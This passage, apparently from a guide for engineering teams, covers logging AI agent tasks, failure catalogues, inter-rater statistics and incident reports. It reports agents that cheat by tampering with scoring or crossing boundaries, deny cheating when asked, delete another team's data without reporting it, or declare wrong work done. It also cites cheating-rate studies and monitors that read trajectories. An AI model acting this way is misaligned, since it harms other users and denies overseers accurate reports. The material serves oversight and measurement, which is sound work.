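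| Tests | The pipeline passed, but none of its checks looks for replaced databases. The pull request doesn't change the pipeline |
| Review | One engineer, who read the plan |
| Outcome | Closed on 3 November, with no comment on GitHub |
| Reason given when asked | "It would have wiped the orders." A developer wrote No. 415 to replace it |
| Agent failure? | Yes. The agent added a change nobody had requested, and it would have deleted the database |
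| Labels | Two engineers, working separately. They differed on the action (modify or extend) and settled on modify because the change adds no resources |
| Follow-up | None for No. 412, which never merged. No. 415 merged on 4 November; no fix, revert or incident by 4 December |

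## How to log what agents cannot finish unaided

An audit of pull requests covers only the work that reached review. The repository has no record of tasks where the agent gave up, ran out of time, or needed so much help that an engineer did the job by hand. A team that wants to know how often its agents need help has to keep its own log, with a row for every task it gives them, including the ones that went well.

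Logging successes as well as failures lets engineers calculate how often agents fail, which they can't do from a collection of accidents alone. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of user reports from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model labeled 17.2 percent of these complaints as involving destructive actions, but the collection can't show what share of all agent tasks involve them.

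### Five ways a task can end

The harness should open a row in the log when somebody assigns a task, because engineers who fill in the log afterwards will probably remember the disasters and forget the routine work. Each request gets one row, however many attempts it takes. Suppose an engineer at the tea shop restarts a stuck agent twice and the third attempt works. The task needed an intervention, because a person had to notice that the agent was stuck. A log of attempts would instead show one success in three, and a log of final attempts would show one in one.

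An intervention is anything a person does to get an agent's task finished correctly, except routine approval. If company policy requires an engineer to approve every production change, the agent has still worked unaided when the engineer approves its command unchanged, but editing the command first is an intervention.

Each task gets one of five outcomes:

- Finished unaided: the result passed a check that the agent did not control, and nobody intervened.
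- Finished after an intervention: the result passed such a check, but a person supplied something along the way.
- Handed back: the agent stopped and reported that it could not or should not continue.
- Abandoned: the run ended with neither a correct result nor a handover, for example because it crashed or somebody cancelled it.
- Reported done but wrong: the agent declared the task complete when it was not.

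The last outcome takes precedence over the others, even if a reviewer catches the mistake within a minute and the agent repairs it. Otherwise a careful reviewer would make the agent's reports look more reliable than they are.

Some of these mistakes come to light late. When the tea shop's agent restarted the payment pods and checkout times fell, the task would have been logged as "finished unaided". By the following night, the correct entry would have been "reported done but wrong". Someone should therefore recheck each row after 7 and 30 days, the same intervals that suit merged pull requests, and keep the old entry beside the new one.

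Handing a task back can be the right decision, as it would have been for the PocketOS agent. A team that counts every handover as a failure will be tempted to write instructions that discourage handovers.

### What goes in each row

The example below is an invented task at the tea shop.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | No. 87, 5 November 2026: stop Kubernetes restarting the payment service while it loads |
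| Expectation | The engineer who assigned it expected the agent to finish unaided |
| Model and harness | Claude Sonnet 5; harness release 41; instruction file of 3 November |
| Permissions | Read staging and production, change staging, open pull requests |
| Stopping point | Asked one question, continued, then submitted |
| Agent's report | Done |
| What the person supplied | A fact: the service needs about 60 seconds to load the full customer records, against 15 in staging |
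| Person's time | 9 minutes: 2 to answer, 7 to review |
| Check | The pipeline rebuilt the service from the merged files; no restarts in 24 hours of production |
| Outcome | Finished after an intervention |
| Looked at again | 12 November and 5 December, no change |

The log has four categories for the help a person can give. A fact is information that the agent could not have found with the access it had. A permission is access or approval that the agent lacked. A judgement is a choice between defensible options, such as whether to roll back a release that also contains a security patch. A correction fixes a mistake that the agent could have avoided with the access it had, as when Palcuie kept telling Claude that a lost cache, not new demand, was overloading the servers. Facts and corrections are easy to confuse. If the 60-second loading time had been in a file that the agent could open,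 the entry above would be a correction.

The time logged for a person should include reading. Answering a question may take two minutes, but an engineer unfamiliar with the task can spend an hour working out what the agent has done so far. Some successful tasks will have taken more of a person's attention than doing them by hand would have.

The exact versions of the model and the harness matter because the harness can change the result as much as the model does, as it did in DevOps-Gym. If a log row names only the model, engineers can't compare it with a row from last quarter.

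### Why "done" is not evidence

A log needs separate fields for how a run ended and whether the work was correct. For FDE-Bench's deployment tasks, Ding and colleagues recorded whether each run ended with a submission, at a step or time limit, or in some other way, such as a reply cut off for length. Of the 952 runs, 226 hit a step or time limit. In 123 of those, the agent's files passed every check, so an engineer who discarded them would have repeated finished work. Agents submitted roughly 720 of the other runs as complete, and 203 of those submissions, about 28 percent, were wrong.

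The benchmark leaves out runs that broke because of an error in the harness or the provider's interface, which makes sense when comparing models. But a team's log should keep such runs, marked as abandoned, because somebody still had to do the task.

Most of the 203 wrong submissions were probably plain mistakes, but agents also cheat, meaning they satisfy a check or reach a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on ordinary tasks and defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table gives the rates for nine of the models.

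| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The tests count three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion freed the space, so a check of disk usage would have passed.

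Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest rate of the 20 models, but it ranked third on ITBench-AA's diagnosis leaderboard in late November. A good score for finding faults doesn't indicate whether a model's reports are true.

The rates are less precise than they look, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is spread. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, but a team whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, so a team can't tell how closely the items match its own tasks. An agent can also be wrong without cheating, so a rate of 0.8 percent doesn't mean that the other 99.2 percent of reports are true.

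The wording of a task may also affect whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with teams of agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anything from a teammate.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated doesn't settle the question. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI, a British government institute, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI found the cheating by having a language model read each full trajectory and look for steps that were outside the task's scope or against its rules. It treats the cheating rates it measured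 as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards institute NIST searched transcripts in a similar way and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. It also warns that some cases may have gone unnoticed.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and compared three ways to detect it: hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. I would not assume that ranking holds for infrastructure, where a wrong configuration often involves no suspicious step for a judge to detect.

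The check has to come from something the agent could not edit, and it has to run long enough for the fault to reappear if it was not fixed. Five entries for the "check" field cover most cases: the agent's own report, a test the agent wrote, an automated check it could not change, a person's inspection, and the behaviour of the live service over a set period. The first two are too weak to support "finished unaided", so rows with nothing better should stay marked as unchecked.

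### What to keep of the trajectory

For every task, the team should keep the original request, the instructions the model received, each tool call with its arguments, time and result, any messages from people, and the final changes to files. It should also save the starting state, such as the commit and the saved Terraform plan.

Harnesses shorten long output and summarise long conversations, so the log should hold both the full output and the version the model received. An investigator who had only the full logs from the DevOps-Gym agent that answered from a summary might conclude that the agent had read and misunderstood them.

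Full trajectories take up a lot of space, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the row for every task, the full trajectory for every task that the agent did not finish unaided, and the full trajectories of a random sample of the rest. The successes are needed for comparison. If the agent restarted something before reading any logs in eight of ten failed repairs, and did the same in eight of ten successful ones, those counts give no reason to blame the habit for the failures.

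Agents should not get the raw log. Some teams let agents learn from earlier runs, and an accepted cheat in that record can spread. In Vaid's experiments, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. The experiments used coding teams under test conditions, but removing runs that contain cheats before agents can search the log takes little work.

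### How to remove secrets

A trajectory includes whatever the agent's commands print, including passwords, access tokens and customers' details. The team should remove these before copying the trajectory off the machine where the agent ran, because otherwise they will have to remove them from every copy.

The most dependable filter takes the actual values from the company's password store and replaces each one wherever it occurs. It should also search for encoded forms. Kubernetes displays stored credentials in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, so the password `teapot` appears as `dGVhcG90`, and a filter that searches only for the original will miss it. Pattern matching can then catch some tokens that aren't in the store, such as one a developer left in a forgotten file.

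The filter should replace each secret with a consistent label, such as `[token-17]`, rather than a blank. The important fact in the PocketOS accident was that a token from an unrelated file reappeared in the request that deleted the database. Labels would let a reader follow that token from one step to the other without seeing it. To test the filter, an engineer can plant a fake password in a staging file, have an agent print it, and search the stored record for the password.

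No filter catches everything, so few people should have access to full trajectories, and the team should delete them after a fixed period. Anyone who finds a working credential in the log should replace the credential and erase the entry.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report metrics, logs and traces. Its conventions for generative AI give the steps of an agent's work common names, so a team with several harnesses doesn't have to translate between them. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, which can contain other spans. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) lists operations including `invoke_agent`, `plan` and `execute_tool`. For the tea shop's incident, one `invoke_agent` span would contain a span for every call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for every query and for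 the rollback. The spans for model calls can record the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of tokens.

According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, these spans record the full content of prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results only if someone opts in. That default is sensible for privacy, but a team that keeps it will have timings and costs without a usable trajectory. Wang advises deciding beforehand which environments may record content, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

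The conventions also include an event for recording the result of a check, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds a score, a label and an explanation. Some other program or person has to do the evaluating. Wang mentions no standard field for what a person supplied, so a team would have to add its own fields for interventions.

The standard is still changing. In mid-2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, and the old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only points there. On 21 August the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release, so field names in older articles may be out of date. A team should note which version it uses and test its output, for which the project provides a tool called Weaver. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026)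 describes agents that write instrumentation and check it with Weaver before engineers review the result.

### What 28 out of 40 shows

Suppose the tea shop's log for the autumn has 40 tasks. Agents finished 28 unaided and five after an intervention. They handed back two and wrongly reported three as done, and another two were abandoned. The unaided rate is 28 / 40, or 70 percent. Agents reported 36 tasks as done, and three of those reports, or about 8 percent, were false.

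Forty tasks are a small sample, so the rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which for p = 0.70 and n = 40 gives

(0.700 + 0.048 ± 0.150) / 1.096 = 0.55 and 0.82

The agents' underlying success rate could plausibly be from 55 to 82 percent. If the shop changed models and the agents then finished 32 of the next 40 tasks unaided, the improvement could easily be luck. With 280 successes in 400 tasks, the interval would shrink to 65 to 74 percent.

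The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is very inaccurate when the success rate p is near 0 or 1. After 40 successes in 40 tasks, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, as if failure were impossible, while Wilson's formula gives 91 to 100 percent.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for uncertainty about whether the recorded successes were real. If the only evidence for eight of the 28 successes is the agent's own report, the success rate in the sample could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

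### Which tasks the agents were given

People give agents the tasks they expect agents to finish. Google's AI Operator, for example, acts without approval only in minor incidents, so its success rate when acting alone would cover only minor incidents.

Suppose 32 of the tea shop's 40 tasks were routine and agents finished 26 of them unaided, or 81 percent. They finished two of the eight hard ones, or 25 percent. Encouraged by the overall rate of 70 percent, the shop assigns 20 routine and 20 hard tasks the next quarter. If the agents do exactly as well as before on each kind, the overall rate falls to 53 percent. Anyone looking only at the total would think the agents had got worse.

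The "expectation" field lets the team compare tasks that engineers expected to go similarly. The team could also list the tasks it kept for people, with a reason for each. Where mistakes are easy to undo, it could choose at random whether an agent or a person gets the next task. Of these measures, only random assignment removes the selection, and it doesn't take many tasks to show whether engineers' expectations are accurate.

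Interventions are also a biased sample of agent failures. People step in only when they are watching, and a nervous engineer may interrupt an agent that was about to succeed. More interventions may therefore mean worse agents or closer supervision, and public data rarely help distinguish the two. Merged agent pull requests seldom show any involvement by a reviewer, but they would not show whether a developer corrected the agent in a private session before opening the pull request.

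### The same tasks with and without an engineer

FDE-Bench includes a small comparison that avoids part of this problem, because an engineer using a model and the same model working alone attempted the same tasks. One practising junior engineer, who had no part in building the benchmark, worked through 25 of its tasks by directing Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, with web search turned off. The engineer resolved 23 of them, compared with 18 for the model alone.

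They had the same result on 18 tasks: both resolved 17 and both failed one. Those tasks can't show which approach is better. Of the other seven, the engineer alone resolved six and the unaided model one. If the two approaches were equally good, each of the seven would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, is

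p = 2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 16 / 128 = 0.125

A difference this large would turn up by luck about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that the engineer's set-up was better, though not evidence that the two were equal. Because only seven tasks differed, p would have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all seven had favoured the engineer.

Even a low p-value would not have shown that the engineer made the difference, because the engineer had Claude Code, while the model alone had the benchmark's simple harness with four tools. On DevOps-Gym's build tasks, with the same model and no engineer, Claude Code scored nine points higher than OpenHands. A similar difference between harnesses could explain some of the 20-point gap in FDE-Bench. Only one engineer took part, and nobody logged how long the sessions took, so we don't know how much time the five extra tasks required.

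A team can run a more controlled version of this test with its own log. It can rerun the tasks where someone intervened, restoring each starting state in a sandbox and using the same model and harness, but with nobody there to help. If the agent succeeds, it could have finished the task unaided, though the intervention may have saved time.

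## How to turn records into a failure catalogue

In task logs and pull request audits, engineers describe each failure separately and in their own words. A failure catalogue groups these failures under named failure modes, so a team can count each mode and notice when one becomes more common. Most of the work is writing definitions that two people will apply the same way.

### Choose what to count

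A team can count failing steps, failed tasks or incidents, and the totals differ a lot. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of 170 failed agent runs, marked every failing step in several sets of runs. It found 55 in 42 runs of Flash, a system that investigates recurring incidents in cloud services, and 295 in 44 runs of Magentic-One, which works with websites and files. One Magentic-One run had 22 failures, twelve of which were the same poor plan to ask for information by email. In a count of failing steps, that run would add more to the total than a dozen short ones.

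Failures are usually best counted by task, because the task log already has the total needed to calculate a failure rate. Incidents are more useful for judging severity, but most failed tasks never cause one, and several tasks may contribute to the same incident. Each task's row can also include the ID of any related incident and the step where the run went wrong, so engineers can still count failures by incident or step.

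### From notes to categories

Labelling starts without any categories. Barke and colleagues had three people read the runs step by step. For each failure, including those the agent later recovered from, the readers wrote down the step number, a short concrete description and a reason. "Restarted the database without looking at its traffic" is a more useful description than "poor reasoning", which would fit almost any failure.

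The team then merges similar notes. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) worked through 385 faults in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle unclear cases and refine their guidelines.

Grouping failures by mechanism puts every case of the same mistake in one category, and a single automatic check can then look for that mistake everywhere. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of 22 incidents in one personal-assistant agent system, first grouped failures by where they happened, but discarded the result because the same mistakes kept turning up in unrelated jobs. In one such mistake, a program read a model's output by line number, so every later field shifted when the model left out a line.

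Barke and colleagues stopped adding categories once new runs showed no new kinds of failure. They then applied the definitions unchanged to 45 runs from other collections. A team with few records will reach that point slowly, so it should keep an "other" category and reread it every few months for groups large enough to name.

### Write down what a category excludes

MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a widely used list of 14 failure modes, includes "step repetition". Two articles by overlapping teams at IBM apply MAST to agents that diagnose incidents, but interpret repetition differently. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) treats it as often necessary, since an agent may query a metric several times to see whether a service is stabilising. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly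 all the repeated tool calls in its data were failed commands that the agent ran again without correcting them.

Those are different behaviours, and only one is a failure. In DevOps-Gym's monitoring tasks, agents often failed because they took too few readings. A usable catalogue entry has to separate the two:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Repeats a failed command unchanged |
| Definition | The agent runs a command that has already failed, with the same arguments, when nothing relevant has changed |
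| Include | Repeats with only cosmetic changes, such as a different order of options |
| Exclude | Repeated readings of a metric; a retry after a timeout or a "service unavailable" message |
| Example | Runs the same query four times after the tool rejects its date format |
| Easily confused with | Malformed command, which covers the first failed call |

Barke and colleagues turn their definitions into yes-or-no questions. A failure counts as an "invalid invocation" only if the tool reports an error in the request itself and the error is not primarily a connection problem or an access block. Annotators can still disagree about what "primarily" means. In one Flash run, the agent's query tool failed to connect and then reported a syntax error in the query. The annotators chose "system failure", but "invalid invocation" could also be defended. A rule to label such failures by the earlier error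 would settle these cases.

### Measure whether two people agree

Two people should now label the same records independently, as in a pull request audit. Suppose two engineers at the tea shop sort 50 failed tasks into three categories. The rows show the first engineer's labels, and the columns show the second's.

| | Misread evidence | Ignored an instruction | Stopped too early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
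| Misread evidence | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Ignored an instruction | 1 | 11 | 0 | 12 |
| Stopped too early | 5 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 16 | 50 |

They agree on the diagonal, which holds 14 + 11 + 12 = 37 tasks, so p = 37 / 50 = 0.74. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two engineers' totals for each category and add the products:

c = (20 × 20 + 12 × 14 + 18 × 16) / 50² = 856 / 2,500 ≈ 0.34

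kappa = (0.74 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.60

The table is more useful than the single number because it shows that nine of the 13 disagreements are between "misread evidence" and "stopped too early". A clearer rule for choosing between these two labels could raise kappa to almost 0.9. The engineers should write the rule and then test it on records that neither has labelled.

Published kappas don't always come from such a test. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 production incidents into 23 failure modes and reported a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences. If they discussed and relabelled the same incidents, the figure partly measures how well they settled their disagreements and doesn't show how closely a new pair of labellers would agree. Shah and colleagues refined their criteria for choosing which software projects to study,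 which raised their kappa for that choice from 0.32 to 0.83. They report no kappa for the faults, which two of them labelled together.

Barke and colleagues' annotators labelled independently and agreed strongly. Their agreement averaged 0.89 across three pairs, though this figure is based on only 30 runs.

### Keep symptoms, causes and consequences apart

An agent that guesses which systems a command will affect may delete a production database, as in the PocketOS accident, or an empty test database that nobody misses. The cause is the same in both cases. Engineers who organise their catalogue by consequence would file the first under "data loss" and probably leave out the second, even though it exposed the problem without doing any harm.

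The catalogue needs separate columns for what people noticed or monitoring tools detected, what the agent did wrong, and what harm resulted. If all three kinds of label are in one list, a single failure can fit "checkout errors", "misread evidence" and "lost orders" equally well, and labellers will disagree needlessly.

Separate columns also let a team look for links between them. Shah and colleagues gave each fault a type, a symptom and a root cause, then searched for labels that often occurred together. For example, failed authentication requests were strongly associated with fragile code for renewing access tokens, so an engineer who sees that symptom again can check that code first. Their columns have gaps. The sample has 385 faults, but the published counts add up to 370 for fault types and 352 for symptoms.

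### What the existing schemes count

A team can borrow categories instead of inventing all of them, provided that the scheme counts the same kind of thing.

| Scheme | What it counts | Categories | Labels for each item | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failure modes in an agent run | 14 | Every mode present | 0.88 |
| Barke and colleagues | The decisive failing step of a run | 9 | One | 0.89 |
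| Shah and colleagues | Faults in the software that agents are built from | 34 | Type, symptom and root cause | None for the faults |
| Paul and Nandy | Incidents in products with several AI components | 23 | One | 0.84, after reconciliation |
| Wu | Silent incidents in one system | 5 | One | None |

The schemes by Shah and colleagues and by Paul and Nandy mostly describe defects in AI products, such as an outdated search index. The largest group in Shah and colleagues' scheme is 72 faults in software dependencies and environments. A team can use these schemes to classify problems in its own harness, but they are of little use for classifying an agent's misjudgment of an outage.

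MAST and the *AGENTRX* scheme fit a task log better. MAST came from systems in which several agents work together, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of its failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds no counterpart for three others, including loss of conversation history, when each agent keeps a separate context. A team should delete the modes that its set-up rules out, because a count of zero for an impossible failure can be mistaken for good performance.

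MAST also lacks some categories that engineers need for infrastructure work. Four of Barke and colleagues' categories have no MAST label: malformed tool calls, requests that no available tool can carry out, access blocks and connection failures. All four are common when an agent works from a command line.

### Which failures were fatal on ITBench

Sebin and colleagues used MAST to label 310 runs in which agents diagnosed incidents from IBM's ITBench. The table also includes rates from Jha and colleagues for "incorrect verification", where the agent checked its answer and wrongly accepted it. Recall is the share of true causes that the agent found.

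| Model | Runs | Mean recall (%) | Failure modes per failed run | Incorrect verification, failed runs (%) | Incorrect verification, successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5 | 2.6 | 66 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6 | 4.7 | 83 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4 | 5.3 | 94 | 50 |

The weaker models' failed runs contained about twice as many kinds of failure as those of stronger models. Fixing one kind of failure is more likely to rescue a run that has only two or three. Some kinds occurred mainly in one model. For example, GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24 percent of its runs, Kimi K2 in 7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

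Sebin and colleagues divide the failure modes into fatal and recoverable. The fatal ones are stopping too early, not recognising when to stop, losing the conversation history, drifting off the task and failing to ask for clarification. Repetition is recoverable, and Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps more often in successful runs (71 percent) than in failed ones (59 percent).

The article calls incorrect verification a "fatal" flaw and the strongest predictor of failure, but also lists it among the modes from which an agent can recover. The rates fit the second description better. If roughly 75 of Gemini 3 Flash's 100 runs succeeded, incorrect verification occurred in 10 or 11 successful runs (0.14 × 75) and 16 or 17 failed ones (0.66 × 25). The agent therefore still found the cause in nearly four in ten of the runs with this flaw.

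Part of the association may also come from the labelling, because labellers who know that a run failed will be inclined to call its final check incorrect. They can reduce this bias by marking each step before they look up the outcome.

Jha and colleagues also report overall shares for all 14 failure modes, led by system design problems at 44.2 percent. They use these shares to argue that their agent design removes over two-thirds of failures. The shares are identical to the ones MAST's developers published for their original collection, so they probably don't describe ITBench. The comparison of failed and successful runs doesn't depend on these shares.

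### One trajectory, labelled from start to finish

Jha and colleagues describe a flash sale that overloads a chain of four services until the database at the end runs out of memory. The memory error makes the database look like the cause, and restarting it helps only until the memory fills again. Suppose this happens at the tea shop, where the agent has instructions to watch a service for 30 minutes before closing an incident.

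| Step | What the agent does | Free note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the alert: checkout requests are failing | |
| 2 | Reads the checkout's log: calls to the payment service time out | |
| 3 | Reads the payment service's log: calls to the orders database time out | |
| 4 | Queries the database. The output has an out-of-memory error and, further down, a request rate 30 percent above normal | |
| 5 | Concludes that the database has too little memory | Ignored the higher traffic in the same output |
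| 6 | Misspells the database's name in a restart command, corrects it and restarts the database | Wrong name, corrected |
| 7 | Queries the checkout after two minutes and finds no errors | Watched for 2 minutes instead of 30 |
| 8 | Reports the incident as resolved | Reported done but wrong |

Both labellers would probably write similar notes, but they could easily disagree about the decisive step. Barke and colleagues define it in one place as the first "unrecoverable" failure and in another as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. The first labeller picks step 5, because the agent never corrected that conclusion. The second picks step 8, because until then the agent could still have recovered by watching the memory fill up again.

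"Does not recover" is a better rule than "cannot recover" because a labeller can check it against the trajectory without guessing what the agent might have done. The choice of rule can move the label by many steps. In a Magentic-One run that Barke and colleagues discuss, an earlier dataset marks step 3, where one agent failed to open some documents, as the cause of the failure. The system then switched to another agent and carried on, so Barke and colleagues chose step 33, where that agent tried to read a file that didn't exist.

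Because the labellers disagree about the step, they also disagree about the category. Step 5 is a "misinterpretation of tool output", which includes ignoring a crucial part of the output, while step 8 is a failure to follow instructions. The labellers should therefore compare their chosen steps before they discuss categories.

Even at step 5, the label depends on what the model received. If the harness cut off the output after the error message, the model never received the traffic figure and can't have misread it.

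MAST allows several labels for the run, so nobody has to choose a decisive step. But the two-minute check is hard to label. It could be "no or incomplete verification", because the agent stopped after two minutes, or "incorrect verification", because the agent checked and drew the wrong conclusion. If annotators keep disagreeing over these two labels, the shop should merge them.

Labellers also need a rule for naming components. In one ITBench incident, the answer key treats a load generator's pod and its Kubernetes Service as equivalent, so an agent can name either. Without a list of such equivalents, two labellers who both blame the orders database could appear to disagree because one named the pod and the other named the Service.

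### How long the failure stayed hidden and who noticed

In each of Wu's 22 incidents, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic check reported that it was healthy. Wu argues that every report on an agent incident should record the length of this period and who finally noticed the failure, because these two facts provide most of the useful information about silent failures.

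The 13-hour case began when the agent finished a task and saved its notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent had no reason to think the name was special, but the program that ran it treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a short code when nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code before sending the reply, so users got no answers even though every component worked as designed.

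In the 60-day case, the operating system was refusing a backup job access to an external disk. The investigators' tools lacked the same permission and returned nothing, and the records listed this empty result as normal. Code mistakes were usually found quickly, while the failures that lasted for weeks were in deployment, permissions and the monitoring itself, where no tests ran.

People noticed about 70 percent of the silent failures by reading what the system sent them, even though it had 4,286 automated tests. This figure understates what the tests catch, because any failure they caught early never became a silent incident. Wu also concedes that the owner may have been unusually attentive, so the percentage won't transfer to other companies. Recording how each failure was noticed is still useful, because it can show a team whether its customers are finding failures that its monitoring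 misses.

Paul and Nandy also recorded detection times. Failures that degraded the output without setting off a health check made up 51 percent of their incidents and took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In a catalogue without these fields, a crash and a failure that went undetected for four days would count the same.

### A report for incidents that an agent caused

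Wu's reports separate three causes: the trigger that starts an incident, the amplifier that spreads it, and the concealer that hides it. In the `HEARTBEAT.md` case, the trigger was the agent's note, the amplifier was a file that could change every reply, and the concealer was the component that removed the code. Fixing only the trigger, such as by telling the agent to use another file name, would leave the other two in place. Wu also requires a diagram of the whole causal chain before anyone attempts a fix, and an explanation of why the incident happened now and not earlier.

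The template below combines these fields with the ones that an agent's involvement adds. The entries continue the tea shop's incident.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The agent mistook an overload for a memory fault, restarted the orders database and closed the incident |
| Records | Task No. 96, 27 November 2026; full trajectory; model, harness and instruction versions |
| Fault in the system | The database could not handle the traffic from a sale |
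| Agent's decisive step | Step 5: ignored the higher traffic shown with the memory error |
| Symptom | Checkout errors returned after the restart |
| Consequence | 64 failed orders; no data lost |
| Access used | Production restart, which the task required; nothing outside the task |
| Human decisions | Engineers let the agent close minor incidents alone; nobody told the on-call engineer about the sale |
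| Trigger | The agent's wrong diagnosis |
| Amplifier | The checkout retried failed requests, which added to the traffic |
| Concealer | Closing an incident mutes the same alert for four hours |
| Why now | The first sale since the agent gained permission to close incidents |
| Hidden | 14:20 to 16:55, or 2 hours 35 minutes |
| Noticed by | A customer, by email |
| Recovery | An engineer enlarged the database and limited retries by 17:30 |
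| Repeat test | From a saved copy of step 4, the agent ignored the traffic in 7 of 10 runs |
| Changes | The harness keeps an incident open until the checkout has met its target for 30 minutes; closing no longer mutes alerts |
| Labels | Two engineers; they differed on the decisive step and settled on step 5 |

The fault in the system and the agent's failure have separate rows because each needs a different fix. A larger database would have prevented this incident without improving the agent. The agent's explanation has no row because it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

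### Blameless review when one actor is a model

Reliability engineers usually review incidents without assigning blame, because people who fear punishment hide details that investigators need. They assume that people acted sensibly on what they knew, and ask why the wrong action seemed right. They also avoid stopping at "human error", because the next person in the same position may make the same mistake.

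The argument about fear applies to everyone around the model, though not to the model itself, which has no job to lose. That includes the engineer who gave the agent access, the one who approved its command and the one who wrote its instructions. If a review blames them for trusting the agent, the next engineer will be slower to report that an agent has done something odd.

The second argument applies fully to models. "The model hallucinated" explains as little as "human error" and discourages people from asking what the model had in its context, what its tools returned and why it had permission to act. Blaming the model can also protect the people who decided to deploy it.

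Naming the model and its version differs from naming the on-call engineer because changing the model is an ordinary technical remedy, while a reviewer wouldn't normally recommend replacing the engineer. Models also differ in how often they take a given wrong action. Investigators can rerun a model from the same starting state, which they can't do with a person. If it makes the mistake in seven runs out of ten, the conditions reliably produce the failure. If it does so once in fifty runs, changing the instructions may achieve little, and it is better to limit the damage the mistake can do.

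An agent may also help to write the report, as Claude did in Wu's study. Wu found that Claude matched symptoms to plausible fixes very quickly, which is one reason to require the causal chain first. In one case, a problem received five successive fixes when copying a single file would have solved it.

### How well language models label trajectories

Labelling runs by hand is slow enough that a busy team will want a model to do some of it. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent about 22 minutes on each Flash run and 62.5 hours on all 170 runs.

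The figures for MAST look encouraging. According to *Ask Your Advisor*, MAST's language-model labeller matched experts with 94 percent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* itself reports 87.5 percent exact agreement on each failed run's main label. The 94 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 14 modes are absent from most runs. If both MAST figures describe the same yes-or-no labels, the agreement expected by chance was

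c = (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.74

which would mean that only about 15 percent of the labels were "yes". A program that always answered "no" would then be right about 85 percent of the time. The kappa of 0.77 is still respectable.

Finding the decisive step is harder. The *AGENTRX* program first writes rules for a run, based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and the steps so far. For example, if an agent says that a shop has 11 kinds of T-shirt, a rule checks that count against the tool's output. The program lists every broken rule with its evidence, and GPT-5, acting as the judge, uses the list to choose the decisive step and the failure category. The table shows the program's best results across several configurations, next to the score for always guessing the most common category.

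| Source of the runs | Median steps | Right step (%) | Right category (%) | Always guessing the commonest category (%) |
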